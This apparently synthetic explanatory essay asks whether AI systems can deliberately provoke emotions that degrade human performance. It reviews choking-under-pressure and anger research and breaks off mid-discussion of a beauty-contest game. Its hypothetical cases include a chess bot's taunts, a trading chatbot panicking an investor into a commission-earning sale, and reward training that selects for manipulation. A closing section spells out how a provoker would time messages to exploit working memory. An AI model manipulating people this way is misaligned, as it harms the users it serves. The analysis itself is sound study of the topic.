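# Can AI systems deliberately induce emotional states that degrade human performance?

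## The question and the terms it needs

Emotional provocation by an AI system means making a person it talks or plays with anxious, angry or distressed, so that the person performs worse and the system, or whoever runs it, benefits. Boxers and poker players have long needled their opponents, and a program could do the same to many people at once, at almost no expense, using a record of how each of them reacted last time. Evidence on whether this happens, and whether it works, comes from several fields, including sport psychology, research on robots, machine learning and computer security.

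The claim is narrower than it may sound. Plenty of software upsets people. An application that crashes the night before a deadline makes its user angry and may well make her work worse, but nobody gains by it. A news feed can leave a reader gloomy without making him worse at anything. For the claim to hold in full, six things have to happen:

1. The system, or the person or company running it, has something to gain from a worse performance.
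2. The system estimates the person's emotional state, or works from an assumption about it.
3. The system provokes: it produces an utterance, move or event meant to cause a negative emotional state.
4. The person's emotional state changes.
5. The person's performance falls because of that change.
6. The system or its operator collects the gain.

### One game of chess

The most famous story of a machine unsettling a person is Garry Kasparov's 1997 loss to IBM's computer Deep Blue, so this invented example also uses chess. Nora is playing a ten-minute game online against a program with a chat box. On move 19 she overlooks a knight fork and loses a rook. A message appears: "You missed the same thing on Tuesday." Her face goes hot. She has six minutes left, but she plays her next three moves in under ten seconds, loses her queen on the last of them, and resigns.

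Every link in this apparent chain is open to doubt. The site may have had nothing to gain from Nora's losing, since a customer who wins now and then is more likely to come back. The message may have come from a script that runs after every large mistake, with no estimate of how she felt (though an assumption that people dislike such reminders would be enough). She may have been furious with herself before the message arrived. A position with a rook missing is also harder to play than an equal one, so one blunder tends to follow another even without a message. Perhaps reading the message made her lose track of a calculation, in which case a neutral message would have had the same effect. And a player who is a rook down usually loses anyway, so losing the queen may not have changed the result.

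To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare Nora's play after the taunt with her play after a neutral message of the same length, in equally bad positions. Few experiments do all of that. One may show that a machine's remarks upset people, and another that upset people play worse, but evidence for one step does not by itself establish the others. If each of the six steps held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about 12%. The steps are not really independent, and a program that could choose its moments would do better than that.

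### Pressure, emotion and skill

Sport psychologists distinguish between pressure, stress and anxiety, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport* (Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues, 2026), a position statement for Australian sports scientists, sets out the usual distinctions. Pressure is whatever raises the importance of performing well on a particular occasion, a definition that goes back to Baumeister in 1984. Typical sources are prize money and an audience, but these create pressure only if the person knows and cares about them.

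Stress is the broader process in which a person meets a demand, judges whether it matters and whether they can cope, and then tries to cope. A long flight can cause stress even when the person has no task to perform. Anxiety may follow when the demand seems greater than the person's ability to deal with it. State anxiety is the nervousness and worry a person feels at a given moment, while trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel that way. A taunt during a game can only affect state anxiety, though trait anxiety may help predict which players the taunt will work on.

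Choking means performing worse under pressure than one's skill would predict. Pressure does not always have this effect. Schweickle and colleagues point out that athletes can also read the symptoms of anxiety as helpful, and that some reach their goals when the stakes rise. A program that raised the stakes for Nora might improve her chess.

A taunt could also cause emotions other than anxiety. Researchers often describe an emotional state by its position on three scales instead of by name. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces the scales to the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from submissive to powerful. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025), which applies the scales to computer-written sentences, gives "helpless" as an example of low dominance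 and "confident" as an example of high dominance. Fury and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, and they differ mainly in dominance, or whether the person feels able to hit back. An experimenter who asked Nora only how unpleasant she felt could not tell whether she was enraged, frightened or dejected, and there is no reason to expect all three to affect her play in the same way.

The ability that the emotion might impair depends on the task. Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and use information while thinking. The Encyclopedia of Behavioral Medicine's *Working Memory* entry gives mental arithmetic as an everyday example, and Nora uses the same capacity when she works out that if she takes the pawn, the bishop will take back and leave her knight undefended. A practised skill, such as an expert's golf putt, needs little conscious control after enough training. Calculation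 may break down when worries take up working memory (the distraction account), while a putt may break down when the golfer starts to control its steps consciously (the explicit-monitoring account).

### How large is a fall in performance?

Impairment is a measured fall in performance relative to that of the same people, or similar ones, when nobody has provoked them. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, an analysis of professional darts, similarly compares how people perform with and without pressure. If Nora plays chess badly after being provoked, her score alone doesn't show impairment, because she may play just as badly when nobody provokes her.

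Studies measure performance in all sorts of units, from missed putts to seconds per puzzle. To put them on one footing, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d, which *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* describes as the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their average):

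d = (mean of provoked group − mean of unprovoked group) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means combined from both groups. Suppose that unprovoked players lose an average of 50 hundredths of a pawn per move, that provoked players lose 60, and that the pooled standard deviation is 25. Then d = 10/25 = 0.4. This is between small and medium by the customary benchmarks, which *Comparison of analog and digital patient decision aids* gives as 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of the provoked players would do worse than the average unprovoked player, compared with 50 per cent if the taunt had no effect. The number of games lost also depends on how close the games are. A small d could decide a fair number of games between evenly matched opponents, but even a large d decides none when the position is already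 hopeless.

### Three senses of "deliberately"

The word "deliberately" can mean that someone instructed the system to provoke people, that training rewarded the system for results that provocation happens to produce, or that the system chose provocation as a means to a goal. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Instruction is the simplest case. The owner of the chess site gives the program a standing instruction to remind players of earlier blunders. The deliberation is then human, and the evidence for it is in the text of the instruction, design documents and messages between staff. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the intention behind an AI system, including its designers, the product or service it belongs to, and its user. Experimenters can also supply the instruction themselves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026),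 a Google DeepMind project, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues instructed a model in one condition to use particular manipulative tactics towards a covert goal. In another condition, they gave the model the covert goal without telling it to use the tactics. The first condition shows what a model can do on request. Tactics that appear in the second come more from the model, although a person still supplied the goal.

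Training can also produce provocation that nobody asked for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Suppose the site's engineers train the chat messages this way, with one point for each game the program wins. If players who read a taunt lose slightly more often, taunts will gradually replace compliments, even if no line of code mentions anger. Nobody means anything by these taunts, and they count as provocation only because training kept them for their effect.

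Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when the behaviour increases its reward during training. They add that an incentive does not prove that the system acts on it, because too little data or too short a training run may keep it from finding the behaviour. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the reward counts. Any benefit from a taunt on move 19 comes several moves later, so a program rewarded only for its next move would have little incentive to learn to taunt.

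To show that reward produced the taunting, a researcher would want to see it become more frequent during training. A better test would compare the program with a twin trained identically, except that the twin's messages reach the player after the game has ended. If the twin does not taunt, reward caused the taunting in the original. Without such a check, the taunting could instead be imitation. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from internet text in which people manipulate one another. A program that had picked up its banter from chess forums might taunt winners and losers alike and gain nothing by it, and that would not be deliberate in any of the three senses.

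Choice is the hardest to establish. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to behaviour. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to wreck the car, even though he knew it would burn.

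The same test would work on Nora's opponent. Suppose an experimenter arranges for someone else to send her an equally wounding message whenever the program stays silent. If the program taunted her in order to upset her, it no longer needs to, and it should stop as long as writing uses a little of its time on the clock. If it continues, the taunts served some other purpose, such as following a standing order to keep the chat lively, and her distress was a side effect. The definition also counts the means to an end as intended, so a program that upsets her only in order to win still intends to upset her.

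Intention in this sense depends on how the agent itself represents cause and effect, so a program that represents no link between its words and Nora's mood cannot intend the mood. According to Ward and colleagues, one can reliably infer intention from behaviour only if the agent responds optimally to every such change in its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, which is a lot to assume of a chatbot. A rougher sign of intention, which follows from a suggestion by Carroll and colleagues, is that the program adapts in ways that preserve its influence. If Nora switches off the chat and the program begins to stall before obvious moves, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than habit.

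All three cases feel the same to Nora, and European law partly treats them the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's main law on AI, extend the ban on harmful manipulation to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The difference still matters to an engineer who wants to stop the taunts. Deleting the instruction stops them in the first case, and changing the reward may stop them in the second. But a model that can work out for itself that an upset opponent plays worse may start taunting again under any instruction or reward that favours winning.

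### Impairment and persuasion

Persuasion changes what a person wants or believes, while impairment makes them worse at what they were already trying to do. Nora wanted to win both before and after the taunt, and she never came to believe that rushing was a good idea. If the program had talked her into a coaching subscription, it would have persuaded her, but she might still have played very well. Researchers measure persuasion by asking for people's opinions before and after a conversation, or by watching what they then sign or pay for. To measure impairment, they need a task with better and worse answers, by a standard the person accepts.

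The distinction matters because, according to Akbulut and colleagues, most earlier work on how AI models influence people concerned persuasion or deception. They study manipulation, which they treat as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Other definitions add secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They would call it coercion if the person sees the influence and does not agree to it.

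A taunt fits badly into this scheme. It is not covert, and it is not coercive either, since coercion narrows a person's options and Nora still has every legal move. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warn against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy and give the guilt trip as a counterexample. Their view seems better suited to provocation, because Nora may know that the program is needling her, and knowing this may not calm her down.

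Persuasion and impairment sometimes overlap. Suppose a sixty-year-old investor keeps his savings in a share fund and uses a trading site that earns a commission on every sale. One morning prices drop by 4 per cent, and the site's chatbot tells him that people in his position are losing everything and that he has minutes to act. He sells, pays the commission and misses the recovery that afternoon. The chatbot persuaded him that prices would keep falling. It may also have impaired his judgment, because his goal throughout was to protect his savings, and on a calmer day he would have looked up the fee and checked how earlier drops of that size had ended.

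The European Commission guidelines similarly link induced emotion to impaired decision-making. The ban covers techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. One example the guidelines give is background sound or images that raise anxiety.

An experimenter could distinguish impaired judgement from a change of mind by asking frightened and calm investors a question whose answer does not depend on where the market is going, such as which of two funds with identical holdings charges less. If the frightened investors get it wrong more often, fear has impaired them. If they answer as well as the calm ones and sell anyway, the message has changed their minds without impairing their competence. The later price cannot show which of these happened, because the same panicked sale would have looked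 shrewd if the 4 per cent drop had become 40.

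## How pressure and anxiety impair practised skill

Fear can reduce a person's ability to think, as when an investor is too frightened to tell which of two otherwise identical funds charges less. Pressure can also cause mistakes in people who can still think clearly. A golfer who misses an easy putt and loses a tournament is probably one of them, and may be thinking too much. Psychologists have produced both kinds of failure in the laboratory, mostly by putting students under pressure with video cameras and small cash prizes. These experiments mainly provide evidence about the fifth of the six steps, in which a changed emotional state makes performance fall, though several also measured anxiety. The pressure came from human experimenters, who gained nothing from the mistakes.

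### Distraction and explicit monitoring

According to the distraction account, pressure impairs performance by causing worry, which takes up working memory needed for the task. For example, a student who starts worrying about failing an exam halfway through a problem can lose track of the number she is carrying from one column to the next. She should still be able to answer a sum she knows by heart, since recalling the answer takes very little working memory.

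The explicit-monitoring account instead attributes the impairment to self-consciousness. A beginner at golf attends separately to the grip, the backswing and the contact with the ball. With practice, these steps merge into a single movement. Under pressure, a practised golfer wants to get it right, so he attends to the steps again and tries to control each one. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes how the movement may then break up into the separate pieces it had early in learning, each of which has to start on its own, with a chance of error at every join. Attending to the steps does little harm of this kind to a beginner, because her movement is still in separate pieces.

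The accounts make almost opposite predictions about what pressure will do:

| Task | Distraction account | Explicit-monitoring account |
|---|---|---|
| A practised putt | Little or no harm | Harm |
| Unfamiliar mental arithmetic | Harm, mostly on the hardest problems | No harm, since the person already attends to every step |
| A decision by a rule the person must work out and keep in mind | Harm | No harm |
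| A decision by feel, learned from many examples | No harm, possibly a gain | Harm |

### Putting and alphabet arithmetic

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the two accounts against each other in a study of 108 students with little or no golf experience. *When Performance Fails*, Beilock's 2003 doctoral dissertation, reprints the study in full. Half the students learned to putt a ball so that it stopped on a square of tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. The other half learned alphabet arithmetic, where they judged whether a statement such as "A + 2 = C" was true by counting two letters on from A.

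Each half consisted of three groups of 18. One group only practised. Another practised while listening to a recorded list of words and responding whenever they heard "cognition", which gave them experience of distraction. The third practised in front of a video camera after hearing that golf or mathematics teachers would study the tapes, which gave them experience of self-consciousness. After 270 practice trials, everyone did 18 more without knowing they were a test. The experimenter then offered each student $5 for improving by 20% over the next 18 trials, and said that a partner had already improved but would also lose the money if the student failed.

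The students who had simply practised and those who had practised with the word list both putted less accurately under this pressure. Those who had practised on camera did slightly better, although that gain could be chance (p < .09). If worry had been drawing attention away from the putt, practice at putting while distracted should have helped, but it didn't.

None of the three groups choked at alphabet arithmetic. Under pressure, each got about 95% of the answers right and answered faster than before. The distraction account can still explain this, because by then each of the nine equations had come up about 30 times. At the start of training, the students took 3.2 seconds to add two letters and 3.9 seconds to add four, as one would expect if they were counting. In the pressure test, they took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. They had largely stopped counting and were remembering the answers, so there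 was little for worry to disrupt.

Beilock and Carr then tested 32 other beginners at two points in their training. The offer of money made them more accurate after only 27 practice putts, but they choked after 225 more. The same pressure can therefore help a beginner and harm a practised player, as the explicit-monitoring account predicts.

### Mathematics

To test the distraction explanation more fairly, Beilock chose a task that filled working memory. In this task, called modular arithmetic, students judge whether statements such as 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4) are true. A statement is true if the difference between the first two numbers is divisible by the third. Here the difference is 32, which is divisible by 4, so the statement is true. The hard problems used two-digit numbers and required borrowing in the subtraction, while the easy ones used single digits. Beilock and colleagues published this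 work in 2004.

In the largest of the experiments, 40 students worked under pressure and 40 without it. The pressure combined the $5 offer and the waiting partner with a video camera about 60 centimetres away. The pressured students were told that local mathematics teachers would examine the recording. On the hard problems, their accuracy fell from 80.0% to 74.1%, while the other group improved with practice from 81.9% to 85.3%. The difference in the final block works out at a Cohen's d of about 0.76, close to the usual benchmark for a large effect, though the pressured group had started about two percentage points behind. On the easy problems, both groups improved to 98.4%.

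The pressured students also reported more anxiety, averaging 42.7 on a questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80, against 32.1 for the other students. Both groups thought it equally important to do well, so a difference in motivation is an unlikely explanation. Some of the extra errors may have come from hurrying, though, because the pressured students cut their time on a hard problem from 8.1 seconds to 6.4, while the others went from 8.8 to 7.8.

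When 20 students met the problems for the first time, pressure lowered their accuracy from 92.9% to 86.7%. After they had practised 12 problems 48 times each, pressure no longer lowered their accuracy on those problems (96.3% without pressure, 97.9% with it). DeCaro, Rotar and colleagues (2010) find the same pattern in several studies. Pressure impairs performance on problems with several intermediate steps, but not on single-step problems or on complicated ones that people have practised until they can recall the answer.

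In *When High-Powered People Fail* (2005), Beilock and Carr found that pressure harmed only students with a high working-memory capacity, and only on the most demanding problems. Beilock and DeCaro (2007) attribute this to these students abandoning their demanding methods under pressure for the simpler ones that other students already used. When the simpler method was the best one for a problem, the switch helped them. A stressor aimed at the strongest performers may therefore remove their advantage without making them worse than everyone else.

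### Golfers, footballers and batters

None of this shows directly that attending to a movement impairs it. Beilock, Carr, MacMahon and Starkes tested this by controlling golfers' attention without adding pressure. They asked 21 experienced golfers to take 20 putts while listening for a target tone and saying "tone" when they heard it. The same golfers took another 20 putts while saying "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its follow-through. Both tasks required the golfers to speak, but only the second made them pay attention to their swing.

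The golfers missed the target by an average of 13.7 centimetres when listening for tones and 19.4 centimetres when watching their swing (d = 1.26). They had missed by 15.1 centimetres in 20 warm-up putts with no extra task, so watching their swing made them putt worse than usual, while listening for tones did no measurable harm.

In a second experiment, right-footed footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom course. With the right foot, experienced players did better when distracted than when attending to the foot. With their weaker left foot, the same players did better when they attended to it, as novices did with either foot. The effect of attention therefore depends on how practised the particular movement is, and an expert can be close to a beginner at a movement he rarely makes.

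These experiments tested the mechanism without the emotion. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2004 study in which the baseball researcher Rob Gray connected the two. Expert batters in a simulator made more errors under pressure, and their swings varied more. When an occasional tone sounded, they had to say whether the bat was moving up or down at that moment, and they got this right more often under pressure. They knew more about their own swing while hitting worse, which is hard to explain if they were thinking about the prize instead. In a later review, Gray (2011) reports that less skilled performers show the reverse pattern and get worse when something draws their attention away from the movement.

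### Being watched and being paid

DeCaro and colleagues thought it odd that pressure seemed to distract people doing arithmetic but make athletes self-conscious. They suspected that researchers had been mixing two kinds of pressure. The prospect of a reward creates outcome pressure, which makes people think about the outcome, while an audience creates monitoring pressure, which makes them think about what they are doing.

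Markman, Maddox and Worthy (2006) had found tentative evidence of this earlier, in *Choking and Excelling Under Pressure*. They gave people one of two nearly identical learning tasks. One required finding a rule, while the other required combining several features into an overall impression, which looking for a rule made harder. Pressure made people worse at finding the rule and better at the other task. The pressure came only from money at stake for the participant and a partner, and nobody was watching.

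DeCaro and colleagues used similar tasks. Students sorted coloured squares with symbols inside into two categories, learning from feedback until they got eight in a row right. In the rule task, a single feature determined the category (for example, red symbols belong in category A). In the other task, three features each counted for or against category A, and the majority determined the category. People gradually get a feel for such a pattern, but few can put it into words while they are learning it.

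The researchers then split 130 students into three groups. One could earn $10 for themselves and a fictitious partner by improving, another worked while an experimenter filmed and watched them, and a control group continued as before. The promise of money slowed learning of the rule, by 0.16 on a logarithmic scale of the number of trials needed, but did not harm learning by feel. Being watched slowed learning by feel, by 0.19 on the same scale, and had almost no effect on the rule task. The watched students had also started to use more explicit rules, as people might be expected to do when they become self-conscious about a decision.

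Both pressured groups felt about the same amount of pressure (4.95 and 5.15 on a seven-point scale, against 4.29 in the control group), but the pressure made them think about different things. A further experiment showed this more clearly. Sixty-five students practised pressing four keys in response to squares on a screen, without knowing that the squares often followed a repeating sequence of 12. After about 1,500 key presses, they were quicker on the sequence than on random squares. The skill score, which is this advantage as a fraction of the time taken on random squares, was 0.10 in both the control group and the group playing for money, but 0.05 in the group on camera. Yet the two pressured groups reported almost identical anxiety (41.7 and 41.8, against 36.6 for the controls).

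The overall difference between the three groups in the key-pressing experiment narrowly missed significance (p = .06), although the group being watched did differ significantly from each of the other two. In the sorting experiments, the researchers analysed only students who had learned both tasks without pressure and who thought it at least moderately important to do well. This filter is sensible for studying choking, but the effects may be smaller among people who care less, and a provoker has to deal with those people too.

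### Attention, effort and appraisal

Anxiety may also change what a person notices. In *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*, Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007) propose attentional control theory, which divides attention into a goal-directed system, which keeps a person on the task, and a stimulus-driven system, which responds to whatever stands out. They argue that anxiety shifts the balance towards the stimulus-driven system. This can make sense for someone who feels under threat, since concentrating hard on one thing is dangerous when the threat could come from anywhere.

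According to the theory, the shift mainly weakens inhibition (ignoring distractions and holding back automatic responses) and shifting (moving attention between tasks as required). The ability to update working memory should suffer less. Threatening distractions should be the most disruptive, whether they are a person's own worries or something on the screen, such as a taunt in a chat box.

Eysenck and colleagues also distinguish between effectiveness (how good the result is) and efficiency (how much effort it took). An anxious person often notices the danger of failing and tries harder, so the result may be as good as usual but take more effort. The researchers cite several studies in which anxious people worried more than others but scored just as well. A study that counts only correct answers could therefore miss the effect of a provocation that makes every answer slower and more tiring.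 In a ten-minute chess game, the player would use more time on the clock.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* tested this theory by combining the results of 58 studies with 8,292 people in total. It found poorer attentional control in people with high anxiety. But the studies compared anxious people with calmer ones, so they don't show whether briefly making a calm person anxious would also impair their attentional control.

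It also matters whether people think they can cope with the task. Psychologists call the situation a challenge if they do and a threat if they don't, and the same $10 incentive can be either. A player who expects to fail has more to worry about. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* argues that a good theory has to explain this appraisal, and that the distraction and self-focus theories are too narrow by themselves because they don't explain why worry or self-consciousness arises in the first place.

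### Stress and thinking in general

Experiments that deliberately stress people come closer to what a provoker would do. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that acute stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. The results for inhibition were mixed, as stressed people were worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at stopping an automatic response.

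Dang (2017) argued that the meta-analysis had put many of the inhibition tasks in the wrong category, which would make the split between ignoring and stopping unreliable. Shields (2017) replied that the categories followed earlier research. Roos and colleagues wanted stricter criteria for which studies to combine. Shields and Yonelinas (2016) agreed that the field needs more rigour, but denied that their decisions had been arbitrary. Neither Dang's commentary nor Shields's response disputes the finding on working memory, which matters most here.

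Recent work supports and narrows that finding. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* (Guo et al., 2026) used a group version of a standard stress test, in which people typically speak and do sums before an unresponsive panel. Participants got worse at a working-memory task but showed no change in inhibition, flexibility or cooperation with a partner. A 2026 review, *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, reports that social stress impaired working memory when people had a lot to hold in mind, but not when they had little. This fits the modular arithmetic results well.

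Worry may impair performance partly by competing with anything else a person is rehearsing verbally. *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention* (Spalding and Nicholls, 2021) explains that this competition would arise because worry is thought to be mainly silent speech. The paper cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Moran that found consistent effects of anxiety on verbal and spatial working memory but not on purely visual memory, where there was less research.

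However, stress can also impair performance on visual tasks. Hunter and Shields (2024), in *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory*, asked 282 people to write either about a stressful experience they had not resolved or about the events of the previous day. Those who wrote about the stressful experience then did worse at spotting changes in a display. A statistical model of their answers indicated that they were paying less attention to the task. The method was mild, with only a writing prompt and no audience or prize, but the result matters here because a chatbot could easily ask someone to write about an unresolved problem.

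Poorer working memory does not always lead to poorer decisions. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes another meta-analysis, which found that stress significantly affected choices under uncertainty only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. In a game where taking risks is a good strategy, a stressed opponent might play no worse.

### When pressure does no harm

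The classic experiments do not always replicate. In a master's thesis, *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, Katsumata (2023) repeated versions of the arithmetic and putting tasks with larger groups. In the arithmetic study, 144 students worked online. They were told about a $5 prize and a partner who depended on them, and a red dot on the screen supposedly meant that the computer was recording them. Their accuracy did not fall, and they got faster. Of these students, 79% said they felt the pressure, but only 43% believed the cover story.

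In the putting study, 109 students took 180 putts in person, with a camera, prizes and a partner. This time 71% believed the story and 85% felt the pressure. As a group, they putted more accurately under pressure, and only 27 did worse.

There are plausible explanations for the lack of measured harm. Katsumata points out that the students had fewer practice putts than Beilock and Carr's and were still improving at the end, so practice may have hidden any harm. They also faced the camera repeatedly during training, much like the people who were protected from pressure in Beilock and Carr's 2001 study. And on the explicit-monitoring account, beginners should improve under pressure. The arithmetic result is harder to explain, because distraction should affect beginners most. Disbelief in the pressure scenario may explain it, although adjusting for how much pressure people felt did not change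 the result.

Katsumata also asked whether some people are reliably more prone to choking than others. For putting, he compared each student's change under pressure on odd-numbered trials with the change on even-numbered ones. The correlation was −0.12, so a student's change on one half of the trials did not usefully predict the change on the other half. Students who tended to worry about sport gained less from the pressure (a correlation of −0.28 between worry and the change in accuracy), but this is hard to interpret because the measure of change was so unreliable.

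Small samples are a problem throughout this literature. The 2001 study had 18 people in each group, and many of the key differences only just reach significance. Katsumata suspects that some null results went unpublished, in which case the published effects are probably too large. The research is more credible because the same pattern has turned up in putting, batting, sorting and key pressing, and because the experiments on attention found it without relying on participants to feel pressure.

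The pressure of $5 and a camera is very different from that of a championship, so laboratory results may not carry over to real competition, and real stakes could do far more harm than those results suggest. Even so, expert golfers in Beilock's laboratory became about 20% less accurate on short putts when she offered money and brought in an audience, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure*. But adding more pressure does not always add more harm. Katsumata describes a 2011 study by Mesagno and colleagues in which experienced hockey players choked when teammates watched and their coach was going to see the video, but improved when money was at stake. With the audience and the money together, they did not choke.

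A more basic objection is that experts do attend to what they are doing. Beilock and Carr's own work provides evidence of this. When they gave experienced golfers an oddly built putter, the golfers had to adjust their stroke and later remembered more about individual putts, which suggests that they had paid closer attention. This finding is compatible with the explicit-monitoring account if the account covers only step-by-step control of a familiar movement. A golfer can concentrate hard on the slope of the green without interfering with the movement of her wrists. The 2002 experiment tested attention to the end of the swing, so it provides little evidence about attention to tactics.

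### What protects people

The best-tested protection is practice under the conditions that impair performance. In the 2001 putting study, practising in front of a camera protected students against the pressure of a cash prize, a kind of pressure they had not faced in training. Beilock reports that Lewis and Linder had found the same in 1997. Lewis and Linder also found that people under pressure putted better if they counted backwards from 100 while putting, presumably because counting left them less attention for their movements.

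The same trick would be a poor idea in an exam. In a small experiment with 37 students, DeCaro and colleagues tested the right and wrong remedies under each kind of pressure. Students learning by feel in front of a camera did worse when they also had to rate their confidence before each answer, but performed as well as normal when they had to watch for a letter between trials. Among students learning a rule for money, watching for letters was associated with worse performance. When they rated their confidence instead, which brought their attention back to the task, pressure no longer had a significant effect. But that group had only 15 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

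Based on these findings, Beilock recommends thinking about something meaningless, such as the dimples on the ball, or moving too quickly for thought to interfere, according to Smithsonian Magazine. She told Discover, in *How Not to Choke Under Pressure*, that timed practice helps with tests. Repetition also protects performance, as the modular arithmetic results showed, because a person who can recall an answer doesn't have to compute it. This works only when the same problems recur. A chess player can memorise openings, but she will eventually reach a position she has never seen.

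### What a provoker would have to cause

A program designed to make its opponent play worse would therefore have to induce a particular kind of thought as well as anxiety. The students in the key-pressing experiment were equally anxious whether they were being filmed or playing for money, but they performed worse only when filmed.

Worry is the thought most likely to disrupt someone who is calculating. If Nora were working out an exchange of pieces with six minutes left in a chess game, she would be most vulnerable to a message about consequences, such as the rating points she is about to lose. The message would have to arrive while she was holding several moves in mind, because at an easy moment she would have working memory to spare. It would probably do nothing if she knew the position by heart.

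A provoker who wants to disrupt a practised movement needs to make the player self-conscious. In a shooting game, a remark about how a good player's wrist tenses before each shot would be more likely to harm her aim than a remark about the prize money, which might have no effect or even improve it. This would be true even if she took the remark about her wrist as friendly advice. It need not upset her much, since the golfers who said "stop" at the end of each swing putted badly without anyone making them anxious. The harm would then come from redirected attention, and step 4 of the chain, the change in emotional state, might not have happened.

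Misjudged provocation can help an opponent. Pressure made beginners putt better, and money improved learning by feel. A program would need to know how skilled the player is and what she is doing at that moment. If Katsumata's results are a guide, a list of people who choke would not be enough, because players who did worse under pressure on one set of putts were no more likely to do worse on the next.

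## What happens when a human opponent provokes the emotion

The experimenters who offered students $5 and pointed a camera at them gained nothing from the students' mistakes. The economists Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas instead gave the means of provocation to a person's opponent, who would benefit from that person's mistakes. Their paper, *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014), takes its name from an incident at the 2006 football World Cup. The Italian player Marco Materazzi made a crude remark about Zinedine Zidane's sister, and Zidane headbutted him. France had to finish the match without Zidane, its best-known player, and lost to Italy.

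### A test of strength and a duel

In the first experiment, described in Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy*, 140 male undergraduates competed in pairs to squeeze a force meter as hard as they could. The stronger man won $5. Between the two rounds, one man in each pair could assign the other up to 20 minutes of dull, unpaid office work, earning 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned. He knew whether his opponent would hear about the work just before the second round or ten minutes earlier.

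Men's grip became stronger when they heard, just before squeezing, that they had to do the full 20 minutes of work. The effect disappeared when they heard this ten minutes earlier. The work was equally boring in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that the men were angry at first and had calmed down ten minutes later.

The second experiment tested judgement instead of strength. 120 male undergraduates played a computerised duel in which they took turns either to shoot at their opponent or to step closer. A step closer makes the next shot more likely to hit, but it also gives the opponent a turn, so a good player waits for a while but not too long. Among men who learned just before playing that they had 20 minutes of work to do, 70% shot first, compared with 25% of those with less work.

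Anger therefore helped the target in the test of strength more than it harmed him in the duel. Assigning the full 20 minutes of work cost the provoker an average of $1.45 in the test of strength and gained him 28 cents in the duel. If these sums leave out the fee for assigning work, anger raised the target's chance of winning the $5 by 29 percentage points in the test of strength and lowered it by about 6 in the duel.

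The provokers seemed to have some sense of this. In the duel, 63% assigned the full 20 minutes of work and 6% assigned none, compared with 45% and 20% in the test of strength. The fee gave every man a reason to assign work whatever he thought about anger, so the difference between the contests is more informative than the figures for either one. Gneezy told Live Science that the men probably did not work this out consciously. Their sense of it was also far from perfect, since nearly half of those in the test of strength chose maximum provocation, which made their opponent stronger.

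All the participants were men, which matters most for the duel, because shooting early is risky. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) found that anger affects risk-taking differently in men and women, so two women might have fought the duel quite differently.

### Guessing 70% of the average

A man who shoots early may be thinking badly, or he may just want to hit the person who gave him the work. In *Anger impairs strategic behavior*, Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos (2023) tried to rule out revenge as an explanation by making people angry about something unrelated to the experiment, then giving them a game that offers little opportunity to punish anyone.

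In the game, which economists call a beauty contest, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 70% of the average wins £10. If two players choose 50 and 30, the third player's best choice is 24, because the average is then 34.7, and 70% of that is 24.3.

No player knows what the others will choose. A player who thinks they will choose at random will expect an average of 50 and choose 35. A player who expects the others to have reasoned that far will choose 24 or 25, and someone who goes a step further will choose 17. If everyone kept going, they would all end up at zero. But zero loses against opponents who choose 50 and 30, so a good player has to judge how far the others will reason and go one step further.

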